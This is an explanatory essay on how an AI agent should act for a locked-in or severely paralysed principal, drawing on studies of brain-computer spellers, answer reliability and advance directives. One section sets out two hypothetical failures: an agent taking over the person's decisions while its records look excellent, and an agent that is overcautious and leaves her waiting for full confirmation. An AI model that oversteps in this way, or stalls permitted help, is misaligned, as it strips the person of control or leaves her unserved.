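# How an AI agent should act for a principal who can barely correct it

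## Who the principal is and why correction matters

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as sending messages, ordering goods or running the equipment in a home. Its principal is the person it acts for, whose wishes it should carry out. Any agent will sometimes misread those wishes, and people deal with this mostly through correction, which means any signal by which the principal stops, changes or reverses what the agent does. Correction is so easy for someone who can type or speak that designers seldom think about it, but some principals can barely do it. Their signals reach the agent through a channel, such as eye movements, a switch or a brain implant, with very low bandwidth, meaning that it carries little information in a given time. The bandwidth of these channels is usually measured in bits per minute, and a reliable answer to a yes/no question carries at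 most one bit. Work on how an agent should act for such a person draws on brain-computer interfaces, disability law, medical directives and research on when AI agents should ask before acting.

*Comparison of tactile, auditory, and visual modality for brain-computer interface use* describes one person in this position, a 46-year-old Italian woman who had had a brainstem stroke seven years earlier. She was fully attentive, and the stroke had barely affected her cortical abilities, but she could reliably move only her eyes, up and down. To talk, she needed a partner beside her to offer letters or whole statements, which she accepted by looking up and refused by looking down. To save time, they had sorted the alphabet into four groups by each letter's importance in everyday Italian, so that the partner could read out the groups before the letters. She could not start a conversation when no partner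 was there.

Suppose she has an agent that controls her room and her messages, and she wants to tell it "can you turn on the air conditioning i am getting hot". *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) includes this sentence in its transcripts of a man who speaks through a brain implant. The agent could wait for all 43 letters, or guess after the first few. It could ask whether she is hot, or read the thermometer and act without asking. If it guesses wrong, because she would rather have the window open, she has to find a way to tell it.

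### Unable to speak, able to decide

The woman has locked-in syndrome, which means she is conscious but almost completely paralysed. *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* (Voity, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms. People with the classical form, which she has, can still move their eyes up and down. Those with the incomplete form keep some other voluntary movement as well. Those with the total form, which other writers call the completely locked-in state, cannot move even their eyes. The usual cause is a stroke that damages the front of the brainstem and leaves most of the brain above it unharmed. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, leads to the same paralysis more slowly. Some people with ALS who live long enough on a ventilator lose their eye movements too. The syndrome is rare.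 In 2021, Norway's national register listed 51 people, about one Norwegian in 100,000, who had had complete or incomplete locked-in syndrome for more than six weeks.

None of this removes the ability to decide, but it does remove speech, the usual evidence of that ability, so onlookers easily mistake the loss of one for the loss of the other. Poppe and Elger (2023) argue in *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases* that it is discrimination to underrate people's capacity to decide merely because they cannot move. Legal tests of capacity also treat being completely unable to communicate separately from being unable to understand or weigh a choice.

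Some patients do have cognitive impairments, though. *Application of Soft-Clustering to Assess Consciousness in a CLIS Patient* describes the cognitive functions of locked-in patients as unaltered, which is too strong. In the studies that Voity and colleagues reviewed, patients recovered comprehension and short-term memory, but many had lasting trouble with complex sentences, working memory and mental flexibility. *Multidisciplinary rehabilitation and eye tracker-assisted communication in locked-in syndrome*, a case report from August 2026, adds that the damage can reach beyond the brainstem into the cortex. Poppe and Elger report that almost half of ALS patients remain cognitively unimpaired, while 14 per cent can be diagnosed with full dementia. An agent should therefore start by presuming that its principal has views and can form new ones, but should still keep its sentences short. If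 the principal is completely locked in, an outside observer also cannot tell whether the person is conscious at a given moment.

### From one letter a minute to conversation

A speller lets a person pick letters one at a time, through a small movement or through a brain-computer interface, which turns brain signals into selections. The Italian woman and her partner do the same thing without a machine. One common brain-computer design presents the options in turn and records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. When the option the person wants comes up, the brain produces a characteristic wave, called the P300, and the software works out which option triggered it. This requires sustained attention but no muscle movement.

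The slowest brain-computer spellers produce about one letter a minute. *Advancements in the application of brain-computer interfaces based on different paradigms* describes one for completely locked-in people, who hear a tone and learn to shift its pitch by changing how fast their neurons fire. In *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, Khan, Kallis and colleagues (2025) report one implanted speller that reached 29 characters a minute and another that took a woman 52 seconds a letter, or 33 seconds with word prediction.

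Casey Harrell, the man who asked for the air conditioning, is at the fast end. He is 47 and has ALS (UC Davis Health, 2026). In 2023 surgeons placed four arrays, with a total of 256 electrodes, in the part of his brain that coordinates speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and language models then turn the sounds into the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. Card and colleagues followed him for nearly two years, during which he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. He also held a full-time job. His earlier ways of communicating, a head-controlled mouse and people expert at interpreting his remaining speech, had given him between six and seven words a minute.

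He could not run a computer by speech alone. "I needed to use a computer mouse to be able to work independently," he writes in Springer Nature Communities' *Living life through a brain-computer interface*. The researchers added a cursor that he moves by imagining hand movements. In tests it transmitted 2.9 bits a second, or about 174 a minute, while spelling one letter a minute transmits fewer than five.

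The table shows how long the request for air conditioning would take on each channel, ignoring spaces and mistakes. The speeds for natural speech and the implanted speller are from Khan and colleagues, and Harrell's are from Card and colleagues.

| Channel | Speed | Time for the request |
|---|---|---|
| Natural speech | 120–150 words a minute | about 5 seconds |
| Harrell's speech implant | 56 words a minute | 12 seconds |
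| Expert interpreter of Harrell's speech | 6.8 words a minute | 1 minute 37 seconds |
| Harrell's head-controlled mouse | 6.3 words a minute | 1 minute 45 seconds |
| Implanted speller with word prediction | 33 seconds a letter | 24 minutes |
| The same speller without prediction | 52 seconds a letter | 37 minutes |
| Slowest spellers | about 1 letter a minute | 43 minutes |

In practice, people would spell only "hot" and let the listener work out the rest, because spelling that whole sentence would take 43 minutes. With a slow channel, the agent therefore has to guess what the principal means even when every letter arrives correctly.

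The fastest devices are improving quickly. In September 2026 the implant maker Paradromics (2026) announced that a first participant had spoken in real time through its fully implanted device, and NIH's *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026) described an implant that conveys speech and gestures together through an avatar. In November, according to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026), researchers at the University of California, Davis, turned one man's brain signals directly into intelligible speech and helped a trained singer with ALS sing a scale.

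All these devices are still experimental, and very few people have one. In a search of the literature up to October 2024, Khan and colleagues found 29 cases of people with electrodes implanted in the cortex for communication, all in research. Harrell's results come from a single participant who could still move his eyes and, a little, his neck, and who needs trained carers to connect the equipment each day. Eye trackers remain far more common (*Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)*). An agent for severely paralysed people will therefore have to work with slow channels as well as fast ones for years to come.

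### What an ordinary assistant takes for granted

Three assumptions that work well enough for most users who type or talk are false for the Italian woman: that answering a question takes little effort, that silence means the user does not object, and that the user will report mistakes.

Suppose she has spelled "air con" and the agent asks which room she means. Harrell could answer in a second or two. At one letter a minute, "bedroom" takes her seven minutes, which she could have spent saying something else. If she answers through a partner, the question takes up the partner's time as well. Tiredness can make answering harder still, since Card and colleagues found that fatigue was among the things that affected how accurately the system decoded Harrell's sentences. A closed question, one with a fixed set of answers, takes much less time and effort to answer, but it offers only options the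 agent has already thought of. Someone who would have preferred to open the window may well say yes to "Shall I turn on the air conditioning?"

An agent can learn from its principal's silence only to the extent that an objection would have reached it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the principal dislikes what the agent has just announced. If she would manage to signal an objection 95 per cent of the time, her silence lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If she would manage it only 10 per cent of the time, her silence lowers the chance only to about 18 per cent.

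An objection can get lost in many ways. The Italian woman can object only while a partner is asking her something. The woman with the implanted speller also had an eye tracker, but outdoor light stopped it from working. A completely locked-in principal may be asleep. Even with Harrell, silence is hard to interpret. Once he could use his implant without researchers present, he left it off on 33 of 397 days, and Card and colleagues can only suggest possible private reasons, such as travel or not wanting to use it.

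Harrell let more mistakes stand than he corrected. He corrected 12.9 per cent of his sentences on screen and left about twice as many, 26.1 per cent, at "mostly correct", including "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". The correction screen arrived only some months into the study, and listeners may often have understood him anyway, so the figures somewhat overstate his willingness to let errors pass. Still, he had one of the fastest channels anyone has had and could see his own words on a screen. Mistaken actions are harder to catch than mistaken words. A principal may never see a message that the agent sent in her name, and if she does, explaining what was wrong could take longer than the matter is worth. Her correction can also arrive garbled, like any other signal.

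With an ordinary user, each of these habits makes up for failures in the others. If the agent fails to ask, the user objects, and if the user misses the chance to object, they complain later. Here all three depend on the same limited means of communication, so they tend to fail together. An agent that asks less to spare its principal will rely more on silence and complaints, which are least reliable with this kind of principal.

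### Taking over, and leaving the person waiting

An agent in this position can go wrong in two opposite ways. One is to take over the person's life. For example, the agent turns on the air conditioning before she has spelled anything, then starts answering her messages, then arranges her week. Each step may be close to what she would have chosen, but after some months she has initiated very little of what happens around her. The agent's records still look excellent because she rarely objects.

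The agent can also fail her by leaving her waiting for things she plainly wants. An agent that does nothing without full confirmation will let her lie in a hot room for 43 minutes while she spells out what a nurse at the bedside would have noticed at once. Designers can easily mistake this for the safe choice because the agent has done nothing anyone could call an error, even though she was left in the heat. With an ordinary principal, the agent could avoid both failures by asking a quick question. Here even a question takes her a long time to answer, so steps that guard against one failure tend to cause the other.

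Little is known about how people in this situation would trade the two off. Harrell preferred his implant to having a carer interpret for him, which might show how much he values speaking for himself, but the implant was also eight times as fast. Khan and colleagues cite a survey in which 72 per cent of people with ALS said they would be satisfied with 15 to 19 correct characters a minute. At that speed, the request for air conditioning takes two to three minutes. It seems many people would accept a slow channel so long as it was their own, though the survey was about communication devices, not agents that act.

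People who aren't paralyzed can also be in this position. A patient who spends two weeks on a ventilator in intensive care may be able to communicate with little more than a nod or a hand squeeze. Someone on an expedition may be able to call home only once a week. They may exchange thousands of words during the call, so the agent can easily ask questions then, but if it makes a mistake an hour afterward, the principal can't stop it until the next call, almost a week later.

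## Checking that the channel works and how much it carries

A nod, a hand squeeze or an eye movement is useful to an agent only if it usually matches what the person means. The agent can't check this by asking the person, because the reply would come through the same channel. Someone has to measure how often the signals are right, and the agent then has to work out how much evidence a single yes provides.

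### Spelling with a tone

A German man with ALS, born in 1985, used four communication channels in four years. He used an eye tracker until 2017, when he could no longer hold his gaze steady. His family then offered him letters from a sheet of paper, reading any visible eye movement as yes and stillness as no. When his relatives could hardly see the movements any more, researchers recorded them with electrodes around his eyes. *Auditory Electrooculogram-based Communication System for ALS Patients* (Tonin, Jaramillo-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) describes this eye-movement speller, which three other people with ALS also used. A voice offers a group of letters, then the letters in it one by one. If the person answers no, the voice moves on to the next option. If they answer yes, the voice repeats the option, and they must answer yes again to select it. The four users spelled roughly half to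 two-thirds of a letter a minute, and a word could take ten minutes.

Because stillness means no in this code, a person who has fallen asleep appears to refuse everything.

By February 2019 the man's eye movements had become too small to use. In March surgeons placed two 64-electrode arrays in parts of his brain that control movement. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers spent nearly three months asking him to try or imagine moving his eyes, hand, tongue or feet, and found no signal they could use. On day 86 they played him a tone whose pitch followed the firing rate of neurons near one or a few electrodes, and he changed its pitch at the first attempt. Holding the tone high for about half a second meant yes, and holding it low meant no. If he did neither, the software recorded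 a time-out, so a missing answer no longer looked like a refusal.

Each day began with practice, in which the software played high and low target tones, usually ten of each in random order, and he tried to match them. Once he matched 80 per cent, the team usually moved on to a speller that worked like his old one. On his first three days with it, he correctly copied his own name, his son's and his wife's. In the practice blocks just before spelling, he got 4,936 of 5,700 trials right, or 86.6 per cent.

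Spelling was much less dependable. The team held sessions on 135 days, and on 28 of them he never reached the practice threshold. He used the speller on the other 107 days and produced intelligible text on 44 of them, when he averaged 1.08 characters, or 5.2 bits, a minute. The researchers say in the published *Peer Review File* that they expect the figure in bits to be inaccurate, because they could only assume which letters he had meant to pick.

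Much of what he spelled was about his care, and he often phrased his requests as lasting rules, which saved him from spelling them again. He asked for his "head always straight", for everybody to put more gel on his eyes, and for his head to be raised high whenever visitors came. He asked for a beer through his feeding tube and for an album by the band Tool, played loud. He asked his four-year-old son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood* with him. He also wanted a better speller, with word recognition, a way to undo a choice after confirming it, and a way to "save edit and delete whole phrases".

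By April 2022, the channel carried less. His spelling had declined and he mostly answered yes/no questions, according to Rivera (2022) in *ICYMI*. The researchers suspected scar tissue around the implant, among other causes.

### How a channel can seem to work

Two of the researchers, Ujwal Chaudhary and Niels Birbaumer, had made a similar claim in 2017, when they and their colleagues reported in PLOS Biology that four completely locked-in people could answer yes/no questions. They had used near-infrared light to measure changes in blood oxygen in the brain while the patients thought "yes" or "no" in reply to questions with known answers. They wrote that their software recognized about 70 per cent of the answers correctly.

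Spüler (2019), in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*, reanalysed the released data and got 49.4 per cent accuracy, about what chance would give. The result did not differ significantly from chance on any of the 42 days. Spüler traced one error to the researchers' averaging their measurements over all the questions and sessions before comparing yes with no across the 20 measuring positions on the head. Measurements at those positions rise and fall together, so their agreement made a meaningless difference look significant. As a check, Spüler shuffled the yes and no labels at random, which should have removed any difference, but the original method still found a significant one in all ten shuffles.

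Spüler did not have all the data and could not explain the accuracy the researchers had reported from live sessions. In *Thought-based interaction*, a commentary in the same issue, Scherer (2019) thought that the two sides had probably tuned their software differently and that missing detail in the original paper made the disagreement hard to resolve.

Spüler raised allegations in 2018. The University of Tübingen and Germany's main research funder, the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), investigated how the researchers had handled the data, and in 2019 both found scientific misconduct. According to the DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019), Birbaumer and Chaudhary had not filmed all the examinations, contrary to what they had written, and had left out a lot of data without making this clear enough. The journal's editors withdrew the paper that December. Their notice, *Retraction* (2019),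 records that the authors refused to sign it and stood by their conclusions. A companion notice, *Retraction* (2019), withdrew the authors' reply to Spüler.

Birbaumer sued the DFG, and they settled in 2022. The DFG (2022) announced that both sides agreed it had followed its own rules and that the sanctions would end on 1 January 2023. The court made no final finding on the misconduct. The DFG never assessed whether the patients had communicated, and according to the editors' notice, neither investigation commented on the method behind the findings. Spüler's reanalysis shows that the released data contain no evidence of communication, but it doesn't rule out that the four patients had something to say.

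The 2022 study has some of the same authors, and the three people who judged whether the man's text was intelligible were all on the team, but it offers a better kind of evidence. Random errors can easily produce a run of yeses, but they will almost never spell out a request for goulash soup unless prediction software is supplying the words. The man also switched to English when he wrote to researchers who weren't native German speakers. This evidence makes it very likely that he was communicating on his good days, but it doesn't tell us much about whether he could on his bad days.

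A channel can also seem to work when it doesn't, even if everyone has handled the data honestly. On their last visit to the same man, Tonin and colleagues trained the eye-movement speller's software on a set of his answers. It sorted 80 per cent of them correctly in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some of the recorded answers and tests the software on those. When he tried to use it, it was right 50 per cent of the time. Scherer recommends testing on answers recorded after those used for training, because brain signals drift. Scherer also describes a speller that required users to confirm each choice several times. For some target items, users had a high chance of selecting correctly even when their control was random.

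### How much one answer carries

Chaudhary and colleagues use a standard formula for the information in one selection. For a choice between two answers it comes down to

B = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where B is the number of bits and p is the share of answers that arrive correctly. The 1 is what a perfect yes/no answer carries. The other two terms are negative, and together they are the price of not knowing which answers are wrong. With p at 0.866, the sum is 1 − 0.18 − 0.39, or about 0.43 bits. So an error rate of 13 per cent costs more than half the information. At 95 per cent accuracy an answer carries 0.71 bits, at 80 per cent 0.28, and at 50 per cent nothing.

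Tonin and colleagues' speller can present a question every nine seconds. They put its rate at 6.7 bits a minute, which requires every answer to be correct. If 86.6 per cent were correct, the speller would carry about 2.9 bits a minute at the same pace.

The formula also assumes that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If the agent asks about something the person has only a 5 per cent chance of wanting, an answer that is 86.6 per cent accurate carries about 0.09 bits on average, because the agent could nearly always have guessed what the person wanted without asking.

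Even 0.43 bits is probably too high for the German man. The 86.6 per cent comes from training trials, in which he only had to match a tone he had just heard. To spell, he had to keep a word in mind and answer correctly many times in a row. The trials were also from the blocks just before spelling, and the team usually went on to spelling only after he had done well. The researchers concede in the *Peer Review File* that good practice results are "not a good predictor" of success with the speller. An agent should treat such a figure as an upper limit until it has results from real questions.

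### How far to trust a yes

Suppose the agent thinks its principal is as likely to want the air conditioning on as off, and asks her whether she wants it on. If her answers arrive correctly 86.6 per cent of the time, a yes is about 6.5 times as likely when she wants it on as when she doesn't (0.866 divided by 0.134). Each yes therefore multiplies the odds that she wants it on by 6.5, and each no divides them by 6.5. One yes brings the probability to about 87 per cent, two to 97.7 and three to 99.6.

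Now suppose it is January and the agent asks whether she wants the window open all night, which it thinks is only 5 per cent likely. One yes raises that to about 25 per cent, two to 69 per cent and three to 93 per cent. In 1,000 such questions, she would want the window open in 50 cases and answer yes in about 43 of them. In the other 950 she wouldn't want it open, but errors would turn about 127 of her answers into a yes. A single yes therefore proves little, because about three-quarters of the yeses would be mistakes.

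These figures assume that errors are independent, but the German man's errors seem to have clustered. If his accuracy had been a steady 86.6 per cent, he would have failed a practice block of 20 trials about one time in eight, and two in a row about one time in 70. Yet on 28 of 135 days he never passed, although the team averaged nearly nine blocks a day, some of them to tune the system. His overall average would be the same if his answers were 95 per cent accurate in 81 per cent of sessions and random in the rest. The table compares that case with steady accuracy when the agent gets all its answers in one session.

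| Matching yeses | Even odds, separate errors | Even odds, clustered errors | 5% likely, separate errors | 5% likely, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 87% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 94% | 69% | 46% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 97% | 93% | 62% |

After two yeses, the main remaining risk is that the whole session is bad. A third yes does little to rule that out, because a random channel gives three yeses in a row one time in eight. If the channel is stuck on yes, repeating the question is useless. This does happen, and Tonin and colleagues excluded from their results any session in which the software had classified every answer the same way. The agent will learn more by asking a question whose correct answer is no, or by repeating the original question on another day.

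Requiring a second yes makes the agent miss more of what the person wants, even when errors are independent. If it acts only on two yeses in a row, it acts on an unwanted option less than 2 per cent of the time but rejects a wanted one 25 per cent of the time. On a speller, a person whose letter group is wrongly rejected has to wait while the voice reads out all the others.

People with unusual wishes, which the agent predicts worst, have to answer the most questions and are still refused most often. Suppose the agent wants to be 95 per cent sure before it acts, and gives up at the first no. If it thought a wish was 50 per cent likely, it needs two yeses, and a person who has that wish succeeds 75 per cent of the time. If it thought the wish was 5 per cent likely, it needs four yeses, and the person succeeds only 56 per cent of the time. The agent's caution is reasonable, because most yeses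 to questions about such unlikely wishes are errors.

An agent can reduce the burden by basing its starting probability on the person's own history instead of on what most people want. The German man spelled a request for beer on four different days. An agent might reasonably have doubted the first request, but by the fourth it should have needed almost no confirmation. Spelling also helps, because a few letters can establish an unusual wish better than several yeses. His first request arrived as "und jetwzt ein bier", with one extra letter, but its meaning was clear. The agent can also ask for less proof when a mistake would do little harm, as with opening a window, which it can shut again.

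### A daily routine

The agent should test the channel every day before it relies on any answer. Tonin and colleagues used ten true and ten false statements in random order, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and "Paris is the capital of Germany". The person certainly knew which were true, and the test took three to seven minutes. Because the split is equal, a channel that always gives yes scores 50 per cent. The agent should use fresh statements each time, and the software that decodes the answers should have no access to the correct ones.

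A sensible pass mark is 16 correct answers out of 20, the 80 per cent that Chaudhary and colleagues used. A random channel will reach it about once in 170 tests. Scherer warns that a score below 80 per cent is likely to be chance when there are only ten trials for each answer. Researchers often treat 70 per cent as enough for communication, but at that accuracy a yes/no answer carries only 0.12 bits. A random channel also gets 14 out of 20 about one time in 17. Ten questions would take half the time, but a random channel would get at least eight of them right about one time in 18.

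A pass shows that the channel probably works, but only roughly how well. Someone who gets 17 right could have a true accuracy of about 62 to 97 per cent. For the arithmetic above, the agent should therefore pool results over many days, including bad ones. It should not use other people's results instead. *An auditory multiclass brain-computer interface with natural stimuli* (Simon, Käthner and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of a speller in which users picked letters by attending to animal sounds, such as a duck or a frog. Healthy students chose the right letter 76 per cent of the time on the first day and 90 per cent on the second. A woman with ALS managed 20 per cent and then 47. She was too exhausted after her first session to try spelling freely, so the agent should also keep the test short and stop at the fifth mistake, when a pass is no longer possible.

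Control can also fade within a day, and Chaudhary and colleagues had to readjust their system by hand between blocks. Before an important question, the agent can add four more known-answer statements, two true and two false. If the channel's output is random, all four responses will be correct one time in 16.

If the person scores below 16, the agent or a carer should readjust the equipment and test again with new statements. They should count every attempt, because a random channel that gets nine tries a day will pass at least one on about one day in 20. They should also check any score of four or less, which is as unlikely by chance as 16 or more and may mean that yes and no have been swapped. People scored worse than chance in a few of Tonin and colleagues' sessions.

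If the second test also fails, the agent should not treat the person's answers or silence that day as evidence of what they want. It can follow the rules the person gave on better days and the carers' usual routine, put off whatever can wait, and tell someone that the channel isn't working. It may still be worth stopping when the person seems to object, since stopping often does little harm.

A failed test shows only that this channel isn't working now. The German man gave no usable answer for 86 days after his operation, then began to spell after the researchers changed their method. But another channel may not help if the person's consciousness is impaired. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* describes two men with late-stage ALS whose doctors had presumed them completely locked in. Behavioural tests could not establish whether the cortex was functioning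 at all, and the case series proposes that the men had a disorder of consciousness. An agent can't tell which situation it faces from failed tests alone, so it should ask for a medical examination and for someone to try another kind of channel.

It should also keep the scores, because they can show a slow decline while the person still has time to prepare. The German man's results with the eye-movement speller got worse over several visits before it failed. He had foreseen losing his eye movements and asked for another way to communicate, and he used the movements he had left to consent to the implant.

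## Taking instructions in advance

People who know that their channel is failing can use what is left of it to say what should happen later. While the channel still works, a rule such as the German man's "head always straight" also saves them from spelling the same request every day. Such a rule, which the agent follows until the person withdraws it, is a standing instruction. The closest equivalent in medicine is the advance directive, a legal document in which people state what treatment they want or refuse in case they later can't say so. Doctors and lawyers have worked with advance directives for decades, and many of the problems with these documents could also arise with instructions to an agent.

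### How an advance directive works

Part 8 of Ireland's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015*, in force since April 2023, sets out in detail how to make a directive. Anyone aged 18 or over who has capacity can make one. Capacity means being able to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to choose, weigh it, and communicate the decision, if necessary through assistive technology. The directive must be in writing, which includes voice and video recordings, and its maker must sign it in front of two witnesses, at least one of them from outside the immediate family. Someone who can't hold a pen, like the Italian woman who answers with her eyes, can direct another adult to sign for her in her presence. The maker can also name a representative to make sure doctors follow the directive and, if the maker wishes, to interpret it.

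Refusals have more force than requests. Once the person has lost capacity, doctors must comply with a refusal if the directive clearly identifies both the treatment and the circumstances. They only have to consider a request, but they must record why if they turn it down.

The Law Reform Commission's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* (2015), in its current wording, also requires a directive to be valid and applicable. A directive is invalid if the person did not make it voluntarily, or later did something clearly inconsistent with it while still having capacity. It does not apply while the person has capacity, or if the treatment or circumstances differ materially from those it describes. It applies to life-sustaining treatment only if the person wrote that it should, even at the risk of death, and it never applies to basic care such as warmth, washing and food by mouth. If the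 wording is ambiguous, the doctor must consult the representative, or the family and friends if there is no representative, and get a second professional opinion. If that doesn't resolve the ambiguity, the doctor must decide in favour of keeping the person alive.

A person with capacity can revoke a directive in writing, without witnesses. Changing one takes the same signatures as making it.

Mental-health treatment is an exception, because a directive may not bind doctors who have detained the patient as dangerous. *On what grounds?* (Joy, Carey and Kane, 2026) examined 287 involuntary admissions to a Dublin unit and found that a directive could have been binding at the outset in 73.9 per cent of them.

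Under the Act's capacity test, someone who understands everything but can't communicate an answer by any means lacks capacity for as long as that lasts. If the German man had lived in Ireland, his directive would have had no force on days when he could spell, but it might have come into force on days when he couldn't, even though his mind may have been just as clear.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which interprets the UN disability convention, rejects this arrangement in *General comment No. 1 (2014)*. It wrote that the person should decide when a directive takes effect and ends, and should state this in the text, so that neither depends on an assessment of their mental capacity. This would suit someone with a failing channel. She could write that her directive takes effect after she fails the daily channel test five days running, and ends when she next passes.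 Carers can check that without having to assess the mental capacity of someone who can't reply.

### Why directives disappoint

American legislatures, courts and hospitals spent years promoting living wills, which give instructions for treatment. Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) reviewed the results in *Enough* and concluded that the policy had failed. They found failures at every step a living will depends on. People have to write one, know what they will want, express it clearly and get the document to whoever will be deciding, and that person has to follow it.

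Only about 18 per cent of Americans had a living will. In one study, all the dialysis patients thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35 per cent had one. Many people would rather leave the decision to others. In two large studies, 71 and 78 per cent of patients preferred their family and doctor to make the final decision about resuscitation.

Later figures vary widely. *Together Till the End* puts the share of US patients with any kind of advance directive at 37 per cent. *Advance directives in patients with head and neck cancer* reports that the share of Germans with a living will rose from 26 per cent in 2012 to 43 per cent in 2017. Among older Koreans, 11.1 per cent had completed an advance directive, according to *Determinants of advance-directive completion for end-of-life preparedness among older Korean adults*. For *A survey of attitudes and knowledge about advance healthcare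 directives*, Redahan, Rock and colleagues (2025) interviewed 47 psychiatric inpatients in Dublin about a year after the Irish law took effect. Five had heard of directives and none had made one, though two-thirds said they would probably or definitely like to if their healthcare provider supported them.

People who do write a living will struggle with the wording. The first forms were too general to guide anyone. When Schneider asked people what their own living wills said, they most often said that they didn't want to be a vegetable. Later forms were more specific, but they asked more questions than people could understand. Doctors also had trouble telling when the document should take effect. In one study that Fagerlin and Schneider describe, doctors and families considered it applicable only once the patient was plainly dying, when further treatment already seemed pointless.

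The people at the bedside often don't have the document. In a study of 182 patients who had completed a living will before admission, only 16 per cent of the hospital charts contained it. Of 998 German intensive-care patients in 2013–14, 51.3 per cent said they had prepared a document, but only 23 per cent had one in their hospital record. In March 2024 an Irish hospital had to ask the High Court for permission to treat a Jehovah's Witness because his family said he had refused blood transfusions in writing, but no one could find the document.

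Even a clear document that reaches the right people may be out of date. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a meta-analysis of eleven studies in which 29 per cent of preferences about life-sustaining treatment changed over periods as short as two years. People often don't notice that their views have changed, so they are less likely to amend the document. Some of these preferences were never very firm. In a study of 201 elderly people, 77 per cent changed their minds at least once when researchers described the same treatment in different words.

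Fagerlin and Schneider can imagine exceptions, in which they would recommend a living will to patients whose medical situation is plain, whose crisis is imminent and whose preferences are specific and strong. A locked-in person's wishes about her head position or the temperature of her room come closer to meeting these conditions than most medical decisions do. These situations arise every day, and she knows from experience what she wants. She also soon finds out whether a rule she has set works, whereas a living will is usually first tested when its author can no longer amend it.

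### Foreseeing life in a paralysed body

Instructions that people write before they are paralysed are less reliable, because the writers have to imagine what that life will be like. *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) covers people already living that life. In 2008, the researchers sent a questionnaire to 168 members of the French locked-in association, asking them to rate their well-being from −5 (the worst period of their lives) to +5 (the best period before they became locked in). Of the 65 people who gave usable answers, 47 gave a rating of 0 or more, with a median of +3, and the paper describes them as happy. The other 18, whom it describes as unhappy, gave negative ratings, with a median of −4.

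The figure of 72 per cent happy is probably too high. Only 91 of the 168 replied, and the researchers excluded 26 of those because of missing answers. The excluded people had more pain than the others, and the unhappiest members may not have replied at all. The share of happy people among all those invited could be anywhere from 28 per cent, if everyone missing from the analysis was unhappy, to 89 per cent, if they were all happy. Members of an association may also have more stable health and more social contact than other locked-in people, and respondents depended on helpers to fill in the form, which may have made them reluctant to complain. Many could also communicate better than the Italian woman can, since 55 per cent had recovered some speech.

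Bruno and colleagues did not ask healthy people to predict anything, so their survey can't measure how wrong such predictions are. But *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviews the wider literature and reports that patients' quality of life is better than caregivers and relatives assume. That quality of life also seems to last. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013. Nearly 75 per cent reported a stable or improved quality of life, according to the summary in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*. But a follow-up can only include survivors, and Bruno and colleagues warn that unhappy patients may die sooner.

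So a healthy person who writes that such a life would not be worth living has a fair chance of being wrong. But people who turn out to be content may still refuse some treatments. In the French survey, 58 per cent of respondents, including about half of the happy group, did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped. An agent therefore can't take its principal's good mood as a sign that she has dropped an earlier refusal.

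Bruno and colleagues think well-being may take up to a year to settle, and they propose a waiting period before doctors act on a newly locked-in patient's request to die. An agent should likewise treat everyday instructions the person gave before the paralysis as provisional, and review them with her once she has some experience of her new life.

### When the earlier text and the present person disagree

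Philosophers have argued over whether earlier wishes bind a person who has since changed. Their standard example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described in 1991. She turned the pages of her book at random and painted the same picture again and again, and she struck him as one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

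Dworkin thought that respect for Margo's autonomy required doctors to follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern whether a person's life as a whole goes well by her own standards. He thought autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by those standards. Margo still enjoys things, but she can no longer judge her life as a whole, so the document is her last judgement of that kind. Dworkin allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat her, but thought that treating her would still violate her autonomy.

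The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that Dworkin expected too much of such documents. Many people have no overall plan for their lives that a directive could protect. Those who sign one know little about what dementia will be like for them, and by the time they find out they can't reconsider. If the disease has changed someone's memory and character enough, it is even doubtful that the patient is the same person who signed. And Margo has interests now, in her paintings and her sandwiches, and doctors would be sacrificing them to values she no longer has.

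Dworkin and Dresser both rely on the fact that Margo can't reconsider. Dworkin concludes that her old decision still stands, while Dresser sees a reason to distrust it. A locked-in principal whose judgement is intact can reconsider, so both views support following her present signal, because it is her latest judgement about her own life and she has to live with the result. Irish law has the same effect, since a directive does not apply while its maker has capacity. For this reason, the High Court declared in 2023 that a prisoner's directive was valid but not applicable. The dispute remains unresolved for principals whose disease has also damaged their judgement, as ALS does in some people.

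The present signal does have to be clear before the agent drops an earlier instruction. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that its principal still wants what she asked for, one contrary answer means there is only about a 25 per cent chance that she has changed her mind. That is enough reason to hold off this time and ask again, if holding off does no harm, but not to delete a rule that took her ten minutes to spell.

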